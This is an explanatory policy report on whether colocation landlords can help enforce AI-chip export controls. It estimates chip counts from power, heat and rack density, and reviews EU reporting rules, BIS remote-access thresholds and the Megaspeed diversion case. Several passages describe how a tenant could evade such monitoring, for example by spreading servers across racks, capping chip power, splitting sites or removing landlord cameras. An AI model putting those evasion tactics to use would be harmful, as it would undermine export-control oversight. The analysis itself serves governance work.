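# Colocation Operators and Data-Center Landlords as Enforcement Points for AI Chips They Do Not Own

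## Who owns, houses and runs AI chips

Colocation is the business of renting out space, power and cooling to firms that bring their own computers. The operator is a landlord that runs and guards the building, while its tenants own the machines inside. Some of those machines contain AI chips (or accelerators), which are processors designed for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Governments would like to know where these chips are and who uses them. The best-known proposals for finding out give the work to cloud providers, which are firms that own chips and rent out their use over a network. A company that buys its own chips and runs them in someone else's building has a landlord but no cloud provider.

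A firm that buys 1,000 H100s in Nvidia's own eight-chip servers and places them in a rented hall has 125 servers to power. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim 2023), a survey of the data-center industry, gives each server a power capacity of 10.2 kilowatts, so the firm needs up to about 1.3 megawatts. This is the IT load, the power that the computing equipment alone draws. Cooling and losses in the building add to it, and Pilz and Heim estimate that these overheads make up 10 to 40 percent of a data center's total consumption. The servers stand in racks, cabinets that each feed several servers from one power unit and link them through a network switch. With four servers to a rack, the firm needs 32 racks, each drawing up to about 41 kilowatts. The industry calls this power per rack the rack density.

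A data-center landlord can give a government decent evidence that AI chips are present, but very poor evidence of how they are used. It has a lease in the tenant's name, an electricity meter, and staff who saw the crates arrive. The seller knows what it shipped and where, but only as of the day of delivery. Border authorities may have fewer records than one would expect. Malaysia's trade ministry said that one data-center tenant there, Speedmatrix, could import AI chips without a permit and needed one only to send American high-performance chips onward, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. The tenant itself knows both where the chips are and how they are used. If it rents them out, its customers know what they are running, but Pilz and Heim note that cloud users usually have no idea where the hardware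 is.

### Six ways to house the same chip

Pilz and Heim divide a data center into the supporting infrastructure (the building, power, cooling and security), the hardware, and the computing the hardware provides, and show that a different firm can hold each. A firm that has both the building and the hardware runs an enterprise data center. In colocation, a firm puts its hardware in another firm's building, taking either racks in a shared room (*retail*) or a whole floor or building (*wholesale*). Landlords usually charge for this space by the kilowatt per month, whereas office landlords charge by the square foot, and Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Report 2025* (2025) adds that tenants often commit to their power for long terms. A powered shell provides only a structure, a roof and an electricity supply, and the tenant installs its own cooling and backup generators.

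Renting out computing is a different business from renting out space. Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), the main form of cloud computing at issue, gives customers virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but run on servers that the provider owns and manages. A customer who rents a dedicated server gets sole use of a physical machine and usually full control of its operating system, but the provider keeps title and can take the machine back.

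The table shows who usually owns, houses and runs AI chips. A remote user is anyone who uses the chips over a network, whether or not they have a contract with the firm that houses them.

| Arrangement | Owns the chips | Holds the administrator passwords | Pays for electricity | Controls the doors | Knows the remote users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental (IaaS) | Cloud provider | Provider for the physical machine; customer inside its virtual machine | Provider, which recovers the cost in its price | Provider, or the provider's landlord | Provider knows its customer; the customer knows its own users |
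| Rented dedicated server | Server provider | Customer for the operating system; provider for the hardware controls | Provider, which recovers the cost in its price | Provider, or the provider's landlord | Provider knows the renter; the renter knows who logs on |
| Retail colocation | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant, through the landlord's bill | Landlord for building and room; tenant for its own cabinet or cage | Tenant |
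| Wholesale lease | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant, usually through the landlord's bill | Landlord for the site; often the tenant for its hall | Tenant |
| Powered shell | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant, often straight to the utility | Mostly the tenant | Tenant |
| Chip owner's own building | Owner | Owner | Owner, to the utility | Owner | Owner |

A contract can change almost any of these entries. The colocation rows are based on the usual arrangement described by the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Activating the Colo Model* (2026), in which the provider supplies power, cooling, physical security and network connections, and the customer keeps control of its equipment. But according to Pilz and Heim, most colocation providers also sell pre-installed hardware and do some of the maintenance. A landlord's technician may therefore often handle a tenant's server without being able to log on to it.

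The important division in the table is between the dedicated server and the retail rack. An inspector might see the same machine in the same cabinet drawing the same power in either case. But a dedicated server is rented from a company that owns it, bills the user for it and can lock the user out remotely, while a colocated server involves no such company. Colocated chips are owner-operated, just like chips in the owner's own building, so a rule for cloud providers does not cover their owner unless the owner also sells computing to others.

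In 2023 Pilz and Heim had the impression that large AI clusters were mostly in buildings that belonged to the chip owner. The main exception came from an industry expert, who told them that Microsoft's Azure often used colocation sites when it entered a new region. Their impression is now out of date. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) counts colocation companies that serve the biggest cloud companies at scale as operators of "hyperscale" facilities, the largest class. EY's *UK Data Centre Report* (2025) also describes large data centers whose business is selling space and power to cloud and content companies. The share of the world's computing housed in colocation sites is less clear. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, put colocation at roughly a fifth of capacity, while Pilz and Heim put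 it at 30 to 50 percent of hardware.

### Landlord, cloud firm, developer, user

In practice, more firms are involved than in the arrangements described so far, which had at most one landlord and one firm running the chips. A landlord houses a specialised cloud firm (a "neocloud"), the cloud firm rents computing to an AI developer, and the developer sells a service to users who may not have heard of either firm. For example, OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with Firmus, an Australian developer of AI infrastructure, for dedicated computing capacity at two Malaysian sites (Wang, *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*, 2026). Anyone who uses an OpenAI model on those machines is two contracts away from Firmus, and would be three away from a landlord if Firmus rented the buildings.

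A firm that runs AI chips in rented data-center space is a cloud provider to its customers and a tenant to its landlord. A know-your-customer duty legally requires a firm to verify who its customers are, assess the risk they pose and keep records. This duty can apply to the firm as a cloud provider, as long as the law in question applies where the firm does business. The landlord deals with the firm only as a tenant with a large power bill. Laws and news reports use "data center operator" for both landlords and firms that run chips, so a duty on one can be mistaken for a duty on the other.

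A current example is Speedmatrix, the Malaysian importer. It is a unit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud firm accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts from the landlord DayOne, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. That is about fourteen times the load of the 1,000-chip hall. The same article lists Megaspeed among the Southeast Asian neoclouds that give Chinese customers remote access to advanced Nvidia chips.

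Megaspeed's contract approvals give some idea of who the tenant's customers are. Reuters reviewed 110 approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals*. Some of the largest deals involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. One was a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Megaspeed booked as a change to an existing computing-services agreement that let the customer rent computing without buying the chips. The approvals do not name the ultimate users or establish that Chinese companies logged on remotely. They also include about $300 million of cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's Singaporean and Malaysian subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so at least one customer in the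 chain was a sister company.

These documents come from the firm best placed to know. Contract approvals are much weaker evidence than login records, and Megaspeed's engineers could presumably have named accounts that its managers never wrote down. But a landlord would normally have neither contract approvals nor login records.

The landlord's tenant list may even omit the occupant altogether. Megaspeed's Indonesian arm gave an address in a Jakarta office building, but reporters found that it was not among the building's tenants. A receptionist said it worked out of the office of another data-center firm, MettaDC, and a MettaDC officer confirmed this (The Straits Times, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). This case involved an office, but the same thing could happen in a data hall unless the lease forbids subletting and somebody checks.

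### Why governments turned to cloud providers

American export controls regulate the movement of goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which require sellers to have a license to send advanced AI chips to certain countries or buyers. BIS has widened these controls in steps since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By autumn 2026, they covered about 40 countries, as well as companies anywhere in the world with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other destinations, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

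Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS, pointed out that the export rules at the time let a Chinese firm use the same controlled chips by renting them through a cloud provider. BIS (2026) has since acted against this with a November rule on remote access. The rule's threshold is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP, the export-control measure of a chip's computing power), added up over many chips. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited by The Vanguard USA in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

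Heim and Egan saw cloud access to AI chips, which others considered a loophole in export controls, as an opportunity for control. An exporting government largely loses control of a physical chip once it is sold, because it cannot monitor how the buyer uses the chip or reverse its decision later. A cloud provider measures its customers' use of computing power for billing and can cut off access at any time. In a table comparing the two, Heim and Egan list "None at this stage" for exported chips under both control of use and the power to halt it. A chip in a rented data-center hall does not fit neatly into either category. Only its owner can operate it, as with any exported chip, but an outsider such as the landlord can still turn off its electricity.

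The fuller case for using cloud firms as intermediaries is in Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Regulators mostly learn about advanced AI from what developers report about themselves, and developers have growing reasons to shade those reports. Banks already keep records and verify identities on the state's behalf, and airlines turn away passengers. Firms that supply computing at the scale of the most advanced AI are far fewer than banks, and each typically serves several AI companies. (The Commerce Department proposed customer-verification rules for U.S. cloud providers in 2024; Shah and Feldman call that effort effectively dead.) Heim and colleagues give such a "compute provider" four roles:

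- As a securer, it protects AI models and data against theft, with guards and locks as well as firewalls and firmware updates.
- As a record keeper, it retains what it already collects for billing and operations, such as how much computing each customer used.
- As a verifier, it checks who the customer is, whether a job looks like the training of a large model or the running of a finished one, and how much computing the job consumed.
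- As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

They judge that keeping records and closing accounts are highly feasible with current tools, and that checking identities and recognising large jobs are likely feasible. A provider that cannot look at the customer's code or data cannot confirm finer details, such as which data went into a model.

All this assumes that one provider runs both the building and the machines. Heim and colleagues focus on entities that "own and operate data centers", and they attribute a provider's power to cut off a customer to that control. In colocation, the landlord controls the guards and locks, while the tenant controls the firewalls inside the hall, the firmware and the passwords. The landlord can still keep records, but if it bills by the kilowatt, it has records of power use and not of how much computing each user does. It can also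 still enforce rules, but less precisely. A cloud provider can close one account and leave the rest running, whereas a landlord that cuts the power to a hall stops every job in it, including those of customers who did nothing wrong.

When the tenant runs the machines, the landlord can no longer verify how they are used. It can still check the identity of the company that signs the lease, but it has no way to classify a job, measure the computing used or identify a remote user. Heim and colleagues do not exempt owner-operated chips, and write that a large company should not escape the duties by labelling its usage "internal provisions". The owner must then verify its own use, and the regulator must again rely on self-reports.

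## Estimating the number of chips from power and cooling

A landlord measures the electricity its tenant's servers use, even if it cannot log on to them, because power is most of what it sells. Compute Law Blog's *Colocation agreements and SLAs for AI data centers* puts retail rents in the largest American markets at $150 to $250 per kilowatt per month in 2025. Wholesale tenants taking between 250 kilowatts and 4 megawatts paid roughly $130 to $190 per kilowatt per month in late 2024. At those prices a 1-megawatt tenant owes at least $130,000 a month, so both sides have good reason to measure power accurately. The landlord can use the same readings to estimate how many AI chips a hall could be running, but the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

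### From the utility meter to the rack

Grid electricity enters a data center through the utility's meter and passes to the transfer switchgear, which switches the building to backup generators when the grid fails. Some of the electricity then goes to cooling and lighting. The rest goes to uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), banks of batteries that keep the computers running until the generators start. Power distribution units (PDUs) divide the current among circuits that run to the racks, where power strips feed the individual servers.

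*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (European Commission, 2024) requires operators to take readings at two points in this chain. They measure a site's total consumption just before the transfer switchgear, with a separate figure for the backup generators. They measure the IT load at every UPS that feeds computing equipment, or at the PDUs if the site has no UPS. Dividing total consumption by IT load gives the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the industry's standard measure of overhead. Nearly every operator has the data to calculate it, according to *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), which covered more than 800 owners and operators.

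The regulation requires only annual totals, but the equipment can do much better. Utilities commonly record a large customer's consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, and a landlord's monitoring software can read UPSs and PDUs more often than that. The interval matters a great deal for counting chips. A cluster that draws 1 megawatt for one week in four and is off the rest of the time averages 250 kilowatts. A half-hourly record would show the full megawatt, while a monthly bill would suggest a cluster a quarter of the size. (Readings every second or so may also hold clues to the type of work.)

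Retail and wholesale landlords measure power in different levels of detail. In a shared room, several tenants draw on the same UPS, so its reading doesn't show how much each one uses. A retail landlord that charges for metered power must meter each tenant's circuits, so it knows roughly how much power each rack draws. If it charges a flat price per cabinet, which Compute Law Blog describes as the most common model for AI servers, it may need only an alarm for overloaded circuits. A wholesale landlord with one tenant in a hall can bill from a single meter on the hall's supply. It knows the total precisely but may have no readings from individual racks, particularly if the tenant installed the power distribution equipment. The landlord of a powered shell may have no readings at all, because the tenant often pays the utility directly.

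The wholesale landlord knows the hall's total power draw, which is the number that matters for a large cluster. Meters in the rack's power strips can record each server's draw, but the strips usually belong to the tenant. Data-center firms also want better shared monitoring for their own reasons. In 2025 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops common hardware designs, called for a secure standard monitoring protocol in a letter signed by nearly 70 companies, according to Compute Law Blog.

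### Heat as a second meter

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling system can be used to check the electrical readings. For water cooling, the heat removed in kilowatts is the flow in kilograms per second, times 4.19, times the water's temperature rise in degrees Celsius. About 24 litres of water a second, warming by 10 degrees, removes 1 megawatt. If the meter on a tenant's hall shows 400 kilowatts while the cooling water removes 1 megawatt, either an instrument is wrong or some of the electricity is bypassing the meter.

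Whether a landlord can measure one tenant's heat depends on the cooling system. In a shared air-cooled room, all the tenants' heat mixes, and the landlord knows only the room's temperature. A wholesale hall often has its own cooling equipment, so its heat can be measured separately. Liquid cooling makes the measurement cleaner still. Coolant runs through metal plates on the chips to a coolant distribution unit, where it transfers its heat to the building's water supply. The landlord can measure flow and temperature on the building's side of that unit, whoever owns it. The landlord still has to add the heat that leaves through the air, since memory, storage and network equipment often have no liquid cooling.

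Control systems read these temperatures continuously, but the figures landlords must report in Europe are much less useful. The European Commission's regulation requires the yearly average temperature of the heated fluid as it reaches the heat exchangers at the edge of the computer room, which can't be converted into an amount of heat without the flow rate. Operators have to report an amount only for heat that someone outside the data center reuses. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) found that just 67 sites had a usable figure above zero in the first round of reports. Water consumption can't substitute for heat data because evaporative cooling uses a lot of water, while a site with direct liquid cooling can use little or none.

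A landlord can learn something about a tenant's planned hardware from a request for liquid cooling, before any servers arrive. The colocation company Equinix said that 22 percent of its new deployments required liquid cooling in 2025, up from 9 percent in 2024, according to Compute Law Blog. The request is informative for now because most deployments don't require liquid cooling, but it becomes less so as that share grows.

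### From kilowatts to chips

The estimate itself is one line:

**chips = IT load ÷ (power per server ÷ chips per server × utilisation)**

Utilisation here means a server's average power draw as a share of its rated power. The rated power covers the server's processors, memory, fans and network cards as well as its AI chips, so dividing it by the number of AI chips gives a power figure per chip that includes a share of the other components' power.

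Suppose a tenant's meter shows a steady 1 megawatt. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. If the hall contains only these servers and each draws its rated power, the tenant has about 784 chips (1,000 ÷ 1.275).

The newest systems come as complete racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, has 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. According to Compute Law Blog, Schneider Electric, which makes power equipment for data centers, puts the latest Nvidia racks at 132 kilowatts when fully loaded. That is 1.83 kilowatts per chip, so one megawatt runs about 545 chips. Because the chips come in complete racks, the likelier figure is 504 chips in seven racks.

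Each unknown moves the answer:

| What the 1 megawatt consists of | Estimated AI chips |
|---|---|
| Metered load, H100 servers at their rated 10.2 kW | 784 |
| Metered load, H100 servers drawing 6.5 to 7.5 kW | 1,067 to 1,231 |
| Metered load, H100 servers averaging half their rated power | 1,569 |
| Metered load, Blackwell racks at 132 kW | 545 |
| Metered load, next-generation racks at 240 kW, 72 chips each | 300 |
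| Metered load, half of it storage and ordinary servers, the rest H100 servers at rated power | 392 |
| Contracted capacity, half of it drawn, H100 servers at rated power | 392 |
| Metered load, no AI chips | 0 |

The 6.5 to 7.5 kilowatts in the second row is Compute Law Blog's figure for the power an H100 server consumes. It is plausible, since eight chips at 700 watts each account for 5.6 kilowatts, but it leaves little for the server's other components. The rated 10.2 kilowatts is better for deciding how much power a tenant must reserve, though the lower figure may be closer to what a meter shows.

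Data centers draw far less power than their equipment is rated for. Among the sites in the European Commission's assessment, the median installed IT power was 1,287 kilowatts, and the median IT consumption was 5.38 million kilowatt-hours a year, or an average of 614 kilowatts. That suggests utilization of about 48 percent, while the German averages give 41 percent. Neither ratio is very precise, because the two medians may come from different sites, and an operator that does not know its equipment's rating may report the building's capacity instead. The data also date from 2023, when most of these sites presumably ran conventional servers. A cluster training a model around the clock should come much closer to its rated power than servers running company databases.

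Idle machines make the true count higher than the simple estimate, while unused capacity and other equipment make it lower. A landlord with both the contract and the meter readings can at least remove the error from unused capacity. Tenants also have good reason to use most of the capacity they contract for. Donnellan and colleagues report growing pressure on operators to make full use of contracted power in colocation sites.

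An outsider with only the utility's reading must also subtract the building's overhead. At the survey's average PUE of 1.52, 1 megawatt at the utility meter leaves 658 kilowatts for computing, enough for 516 H100s at rated power. European sites above 10 megawatts averaged 1.21, which would leave enough for 648. The error from not knowing a building's PUE is small compared with the error from not knowing what the machines are. In a colocation building, the utility meter also combines all the tenants' power use, which is a larger problem than the overhead.

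### The American thresholds in megawatts

The November 2026 U.S. remote-access rule sets a limit of 12 million TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second without a shortcut that skips zeros, so each chip has 15,832 TPP. The limit therefore equals about 758 H100s, close to TechCrunch's estimate of 750. Servers holding that many chips need 0.97 megawatts at rated power, or 0.6 to 0.7 megawatts based on Compute Law Blog's figure for what they consume.

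Other chips of that generation give similar counts. In a January rule on exports to China, BIS (2026) placed both Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X below 21,000 TPP, so a tenant would need at least 572 of either to pass the limit. The counts differ for Blackwell and its successors, which the table covers using the same method, Nvidia's listed speeds, and the rack power figures above. Nvidia's listed speed for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is preliminary, and applying Schneider Electric's 240-kilowatt forecast to it is an assumption.

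| System | TPP per chip | Power per chip | Chips for 12 million TPP | IT load for 12 million TPP | TPP that 10 MW can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 15,832 | 1.28 kW | 758 | 0.97 MW | 124 million |
| GB200 rack (Blackwell) | 40,000 | 1.83 kW | 300 | 0.55 MW | 218 million |
| GB300 rack (later Blackwell) | 60,000 | 1.83 kW | 200 | 0.37 MW | 327 million |
| Rubin rack | 140,000 | 3.33 kW | 86 | 0.29 MW | 420 million |

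The IT load at the limit falls from about 1 megawatt to less than a third of that, even though each new chip uses more electricity than the H100. Part of the gain from GB200 to GB300 comes from faster four-bit arithmetic, which the export measure counts in full even though it is useful for only some AI work.

The other threshold is 10 megawatts of capacity for servers with advanced chips. Under BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a data center with that capacity merits additional scrutiny from chip sellers. That is enough for about 7,800 H100s or 5,450 Blackwell chips. If a seller applied the threshold to the whole building's supply instead, a PUE of 1.52 would reduce the number of H100s to about 5,200.

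Speedmatrix, the Malaysian tenant accused of passing on Nvidia chips, had rented 18 megawatts. If that was all IT load, it could have powered about 14,000 H100s or 9,800 GB200 chips, which would be 19 to 33 times the 12 million TPP limit. These are the most chips it could have run at rated power, and the hall may have held far fewer.

### Ruling chips out

Power draw is much better evidence that a large cluster is not running than that one is. For example, 7,800 H100s cannot train a model on 500 kilowatts. To rule out 12 million TPP, though, a landlord would have to assume that the tenant has the most efficient chip on the market. A peak of 700 kilowatts rules out 758 H100s running at their rated power but not 200 GB300 chips. To rule out that much computing power, the peak would now have to be somewhere below 300 kilowatts, and a tenant could get under even that by capping its chips' power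 and accepting slower work. It could also split its chips among several sites.

Chips that are switched off draw no power, so power readings miss them. This may matter less than it seems, because no one can rent time on a chip that is off. An unexpectedly low reading can also be useful. Suppose a seller's records show that a hall received 1,000 H100s, but over several months the hall never draws more than 200 kilowatts. At 6.5 kilowatts per eight-chip server, fewer than 250 of those chips could have been working at once. The others are either idle or somewhere else. AI chips are too expensive for most firms to leave unused, so a reading this low is a good reason to visit the hall and count them.

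High power use, by contrast, cannot prove a breach, because meter readings do not show who the customers are. The remote-access limit applies to computing provided to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other places (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), and it can count linked data centers together. A 1-megawatt hall with one Chinese customer may therefore be over the limit, while a 100-megawatt site with no such customers is far below it.

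Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose both their power use and their imports of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips Nvidia sells for AI, according to The Vanguard USA. The two records are far more useful together than separately, because the import record shows the type of chip, which removes the largest error in the formula, and the power record gives some idea of whether those chips are running.

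Under a fixed megawatt threshold, exempt sites can also run more computing with each generation of chips. By the figures in the table, a site just under 10 megawatts could run 124 million TPP with H100s and more than three times as much with Rubin. Meanwhile, ordinary growth brings more sites above the threshold. The share of facilities with at least 30 megawatts of IT capacity doubled from 12 percent in 2023 to 24 percent in 2026 in surveys by the Uptime Institute (2026), which certifies and advises data centers.

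Lowering the power trigger would not help much. A trigger of 300 kilowatts would match the TPP limit for the newest chips, but 608 of the 770 European sites in the Commission's data reported more than 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. It would therefore cover most sizable commercial data centers, few of which are likely to have anything to do with export controls. Power thresholds make sense for deciding whom to ask about their chips, but not for defining what is unlawful.

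### What rack density adds

One tenant drawing 1 megawatt might fill 200 racks at 5 kilowatts each, while another might fill eight racks at 125 kilowatts each. The landlord usually knows which kind of tenant it has before the lease starts, because it has to provide circuits and cooling to match.

A Blackwell rack, at 132 kilowatts, is far above the 2026 average in two surveys of rack density. Donnellan and colleagues asked operators for the most common density in their data center, and in 2026 the average answer passed 11 kilowatts for the first time. Without a few new facilities whose typical racks exceed 30 kilowatts, that average would be 7.8. The most common range is still 4 to 5 kilowatts. AFCOM, an association of data-center managers, found an average of 27 kilowatts per rack in 2026, up from 16 the year before, according to Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density*. The two surveys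 have different respondents, and a few very dense racks raise an average over all racks more than they raise the most common value.

A tenant can keep H100 racks from standing out by putting fewer servers in each one. A rack with four H100 servers draws up to 41 kilowatts, but a rack with one draws about 10, which is roughly what Donnellan and colleagues expect for most new racks of ordinary servers. To hide 758 H100s this way, a tenant would spread 95 servers over 95 racks instead of 24. It would pay for about four times the space and need much longer network cables, which might be acceptable if the alternative is losing the chips. The owner of a GB200 rack cannot spread out its 72 chips, because they work as one system through wiring inside the rack. Power density is therefore a better signal for the newest chips than for older ones.

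A rack of other equipment can draw as much power as a rack of AI chips, particularly below 50 kilowatts. In the Uptime survey, 24 percent of operators had at least some racks of 30 kilowatts or more. About six in ten respondents said business software such as databases was driving their densest racks, the most common answer. Only 21 percent named training generative AI models, and the same share named running them. Mainframes and virtual desktops (office computers that run on a central server) also push racks towards 50 kilowatts.

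Above 50 kilowatts per rack, scientific and engineering computing and AI training become the main causes of high power density. About one in seven operators has racks that dense. Many scientific clusters use the same Nvidia chips as AI training, so a landlord could identify the hardware correctly but misjudge its purpose. Cryptocurrency miners also pack machines tightly and run them day and night. A rack above 100 kilowatts is decent evidence of some kind of accelerator, but that accelerator could be running a weather model or a chatbot.

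### What European landlords have to report

Europe has gone further than most places in collecting such figures, though its aim is to save energy. A European Commission regulation requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report. In colocation, it defines the operator as the firm that sells the space, power and cooling, so the duty covers machines the landlord does not own. By 15 May each year, the landlord must report the previous year's total energy and IT energy, along with installed IT power, floor area, water use and cooling temperatures. A cluster that started up in January 2026 would first appear in a report due in May 2027.

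The European duty starts at 500 kilowatts, which is enough power for about 390 H100s. Their combined TPP is roughly half the American limit. Three GB300 racks at 132 kilowatts each would exceed the American limit but draw only 396 kilowatts, so they would not trigger the European duty if they were the only equipment at the site.

The regulation also requires operators to report an indicator of computing capacity, which is the sum of their servers' performance ratings. The sum must include at least the servers installed since the regulation took effect, on 6 June 2024 according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-center association EUDCA. Landlords get some leeway because they don't own the servers. For the first two reporting periods, a landlord that cannot collect the data may give an estimate and indicate how much of the computer-room floor it covers. It may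 also extrapolate from servers that make up at least 90 percent of the new installed power, or gather figures from its tenants through an anonymous internal system. The anonymity protects tenants' business secrets, but even a landlord with a complete total may not know how much computing capacity each tenant has.

The first round of reports produced good data on electricity but poor data on almost everything else that would help to count chips. By June 2025, 770 sites had reported, 54 percent of them colocation sites. The European Commission's assessment, which the consultancy EY and two research organisations prepared, puts this at 35 percent of an estimated 2,199 data centers in the EU. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the others were large enough to have to report. Five countries supplied nothing, and Estonia gave only ranges for three sites, which the assessment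 left out. Of the reporting sites, 96.3 percent gave a valid figure for IT energy, so most operators can clearly measure the number that goes into the chip formula. The consultants were less satisfied with the data as a whole. About a quarter of the sites failed at least one plausibility check, such as those on PUE and hours at full load.

Colocation firms had particular trouble with data from inside the servers. According to the assessment, they may have no direct access to it, and contracts and confidentiality clauses can prevent them from passing on what they do have. Some could not assemble figures for a whole site because their tenants' equipment was too fragmented. The server-capacity indicator, the only figure in the scheme that describes computing rather than electricity, also had defects that tenants' cooperation would not have fixed. It may have been too vague, and it worked worst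 for AI chips because it could not capture the performance of GPU-based servers.

Even a government with the full database could not identify an AI tenant, because the reports cover whole sites and do not break the figures down by tenant or count AI chips. Dividing installed power by computer-room area gives an average density, which can hide one very dense hall among several ordinary ones. The Commission and the country where the site is located can see the individual reports but must keep them confidential. Everyone else can see only totals and averages for each country and for the EU.

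While the regulation was still a draft, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked the Commission to clarify which data points colocation operators would be able to disclose by 2026. The Commission published a draft rating scheme for data centers in March 2026 and a revised draft on 2 July, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. The proposal would drop the indicators for data traffic and further relax the reporting requirements for colocation operators, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*.

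## Checking which chips are present

A meter cannot show what kind of machine is drawing the power, but landlords also handle their tenants' equipment. Their staff receive the crates, check the identity of the engineers who unpack them and sometimes install the servers. A landlord that combined its records of this work with its power readings could count a cooperative tenant's chips fairly well. The records rarely mention chips, though, because landlords keep them mainly to prevent theft and to bill for work.

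### What landlords record

A tenant usually has to announce a delivery. Under Equinix's *Platform Security and Hardening*, it must open a ticket before it can receive equipment, and a shipping department outside the tenants' area handles the boxes. The sample order in Equinix's *Schedule shipments* gives the carrier, the number of boxes, the tracking numbers and the tenant's cage, but no serial numbers. Another operator, Summit, also asks for a description of the contents in its *Data Center Shipments*, and gives "servers" as an example. An operator might therefore log a delivery of 125 H100 servers as 125 boxes of servers, just as it would log a delivery of ordinary web servers.

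Departures leave a slightly better record. Equinix requires the tenant to list on a ticket any equipment that visitors want to take out but did not bring in that day, clearly enough for staff to identify it. For shipments, Equinix asks for the size, weight and number of boxes or pallets, and may inspect them under its *Outbound Shipments from an IBX*. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so a shipment of 125 would weigh about 16 tonnes and be hard to miss. Single chips are much easier to miss because Nvidia also sells the H100 as a card that fits in a backpack, though guards may search bags where the law allows.

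Landlords know far more about their visitors than about the hardware. Equinix requires visitors to show government photo identification that matches a name on the visitor list, and it takes a photograph and a biometric scan of first-time contacts. Card and fingerprint readers then record which areas visitors enter. An investigator could use these logs to find out which company's engineers maintain a cluster, and it may not be the company on the lease.

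According to Equinix's *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments*, the standard camera in a private cage points at the door, while cameras in shared rooms cover the entrances and aisles. A camera on the door should record a crate leaving but may never show the racks. Each site keeps its footage only for a set period, so if a diversion is discovered a year later, the video may be gone.

A retail landlord could record much more if its tenant asked. Equinix's *Physical Audit Service* offers an inventory of devices, a power audit and diagrams of the racks. According to *About Smart Hands*, Equinix's technicians will also install equipment, photograph it and write down serial numbers. Tenants can order extra cameras that cover every row of their cage, and reports on their power use and on who entered the cage. Equinix already sells most of what a chip count requires, but the tenant places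 the order, and Equinix otherwise bans photography, partly to keep its customers anonymous. To get these counts, a government would mostly need to change who can order them.

The tenant can also reduce what the landlord sees. Equinix will move the standard camera outside the cage at the tenant's expense. It will remove its locks and card readers so the tenant can install a different system, though it keeps the right to enter in an emergency. A bank might want these changes as much as a smuggler would, so requesting them is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

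It is unclear how often landlords record serial numbers without being asked. In a 2014 mailing-list exchange among network engineers (Evans, *Process for installing new kit in existing racks in .au data centres?*), one participant wrote that Equinix's American sites wanted asset or serial numbers for installed equipment. Brad Evans replied that they had never asked him for any, and that procedures differed between countries and possibly between cities. These are old anecdotes, but a regulator should not assume a list of serial numbers exists.

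All of this applies to retail colocation. A tenant that rents a whole hall often controls its doors, and may run its own cameras and receive its own freight. The landlord may still log trucks at the site gate, and its engineers see the racks if they maintain the cooling inside. In a powered shell, the tenant may control the gate as well. Large AI clusters are more likely to be in halls and whole buildings than in cages, so landlords probably have the least complete records on the clusters that matter most.

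### Counting 1,000 chips

Suppose a landlord wants to check that a tenant has 1,000 H100s in its hall, and the tenant agrees to help. The chips would be in 125 servers across 32 racks.

The count begins with the tenant's list, which should give the model, serial number and rack position of every server. The list is useful even though it proves only what the tenant claims, because a tenant that has submitted 125 serial numbers can no longer change its account to match what the landlord finds.

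The next check is the landlord's delivery records. If the landlord logged only 80 server crates, the other 45 servers, with 360 chips, either arrived some other way or never arrived. If it logged 125, enough boxes reached the loading dock, and the carrier can use the tracking numbers to confirm where it collected them, but the contents are still unconfirmed. The landlord also has to subtract everything that has left since, and one unrecorded departure makes every later count too high.

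A technician then walks through the hall and counts the servers. An eight-chip server is several times taller than most ordinary servers, so someone who knows the model can usually recognise it from the front. The count shows that the right number of cases are in the racks, but not that the chips are inside them, because a closed case looks the same with or without its chips.

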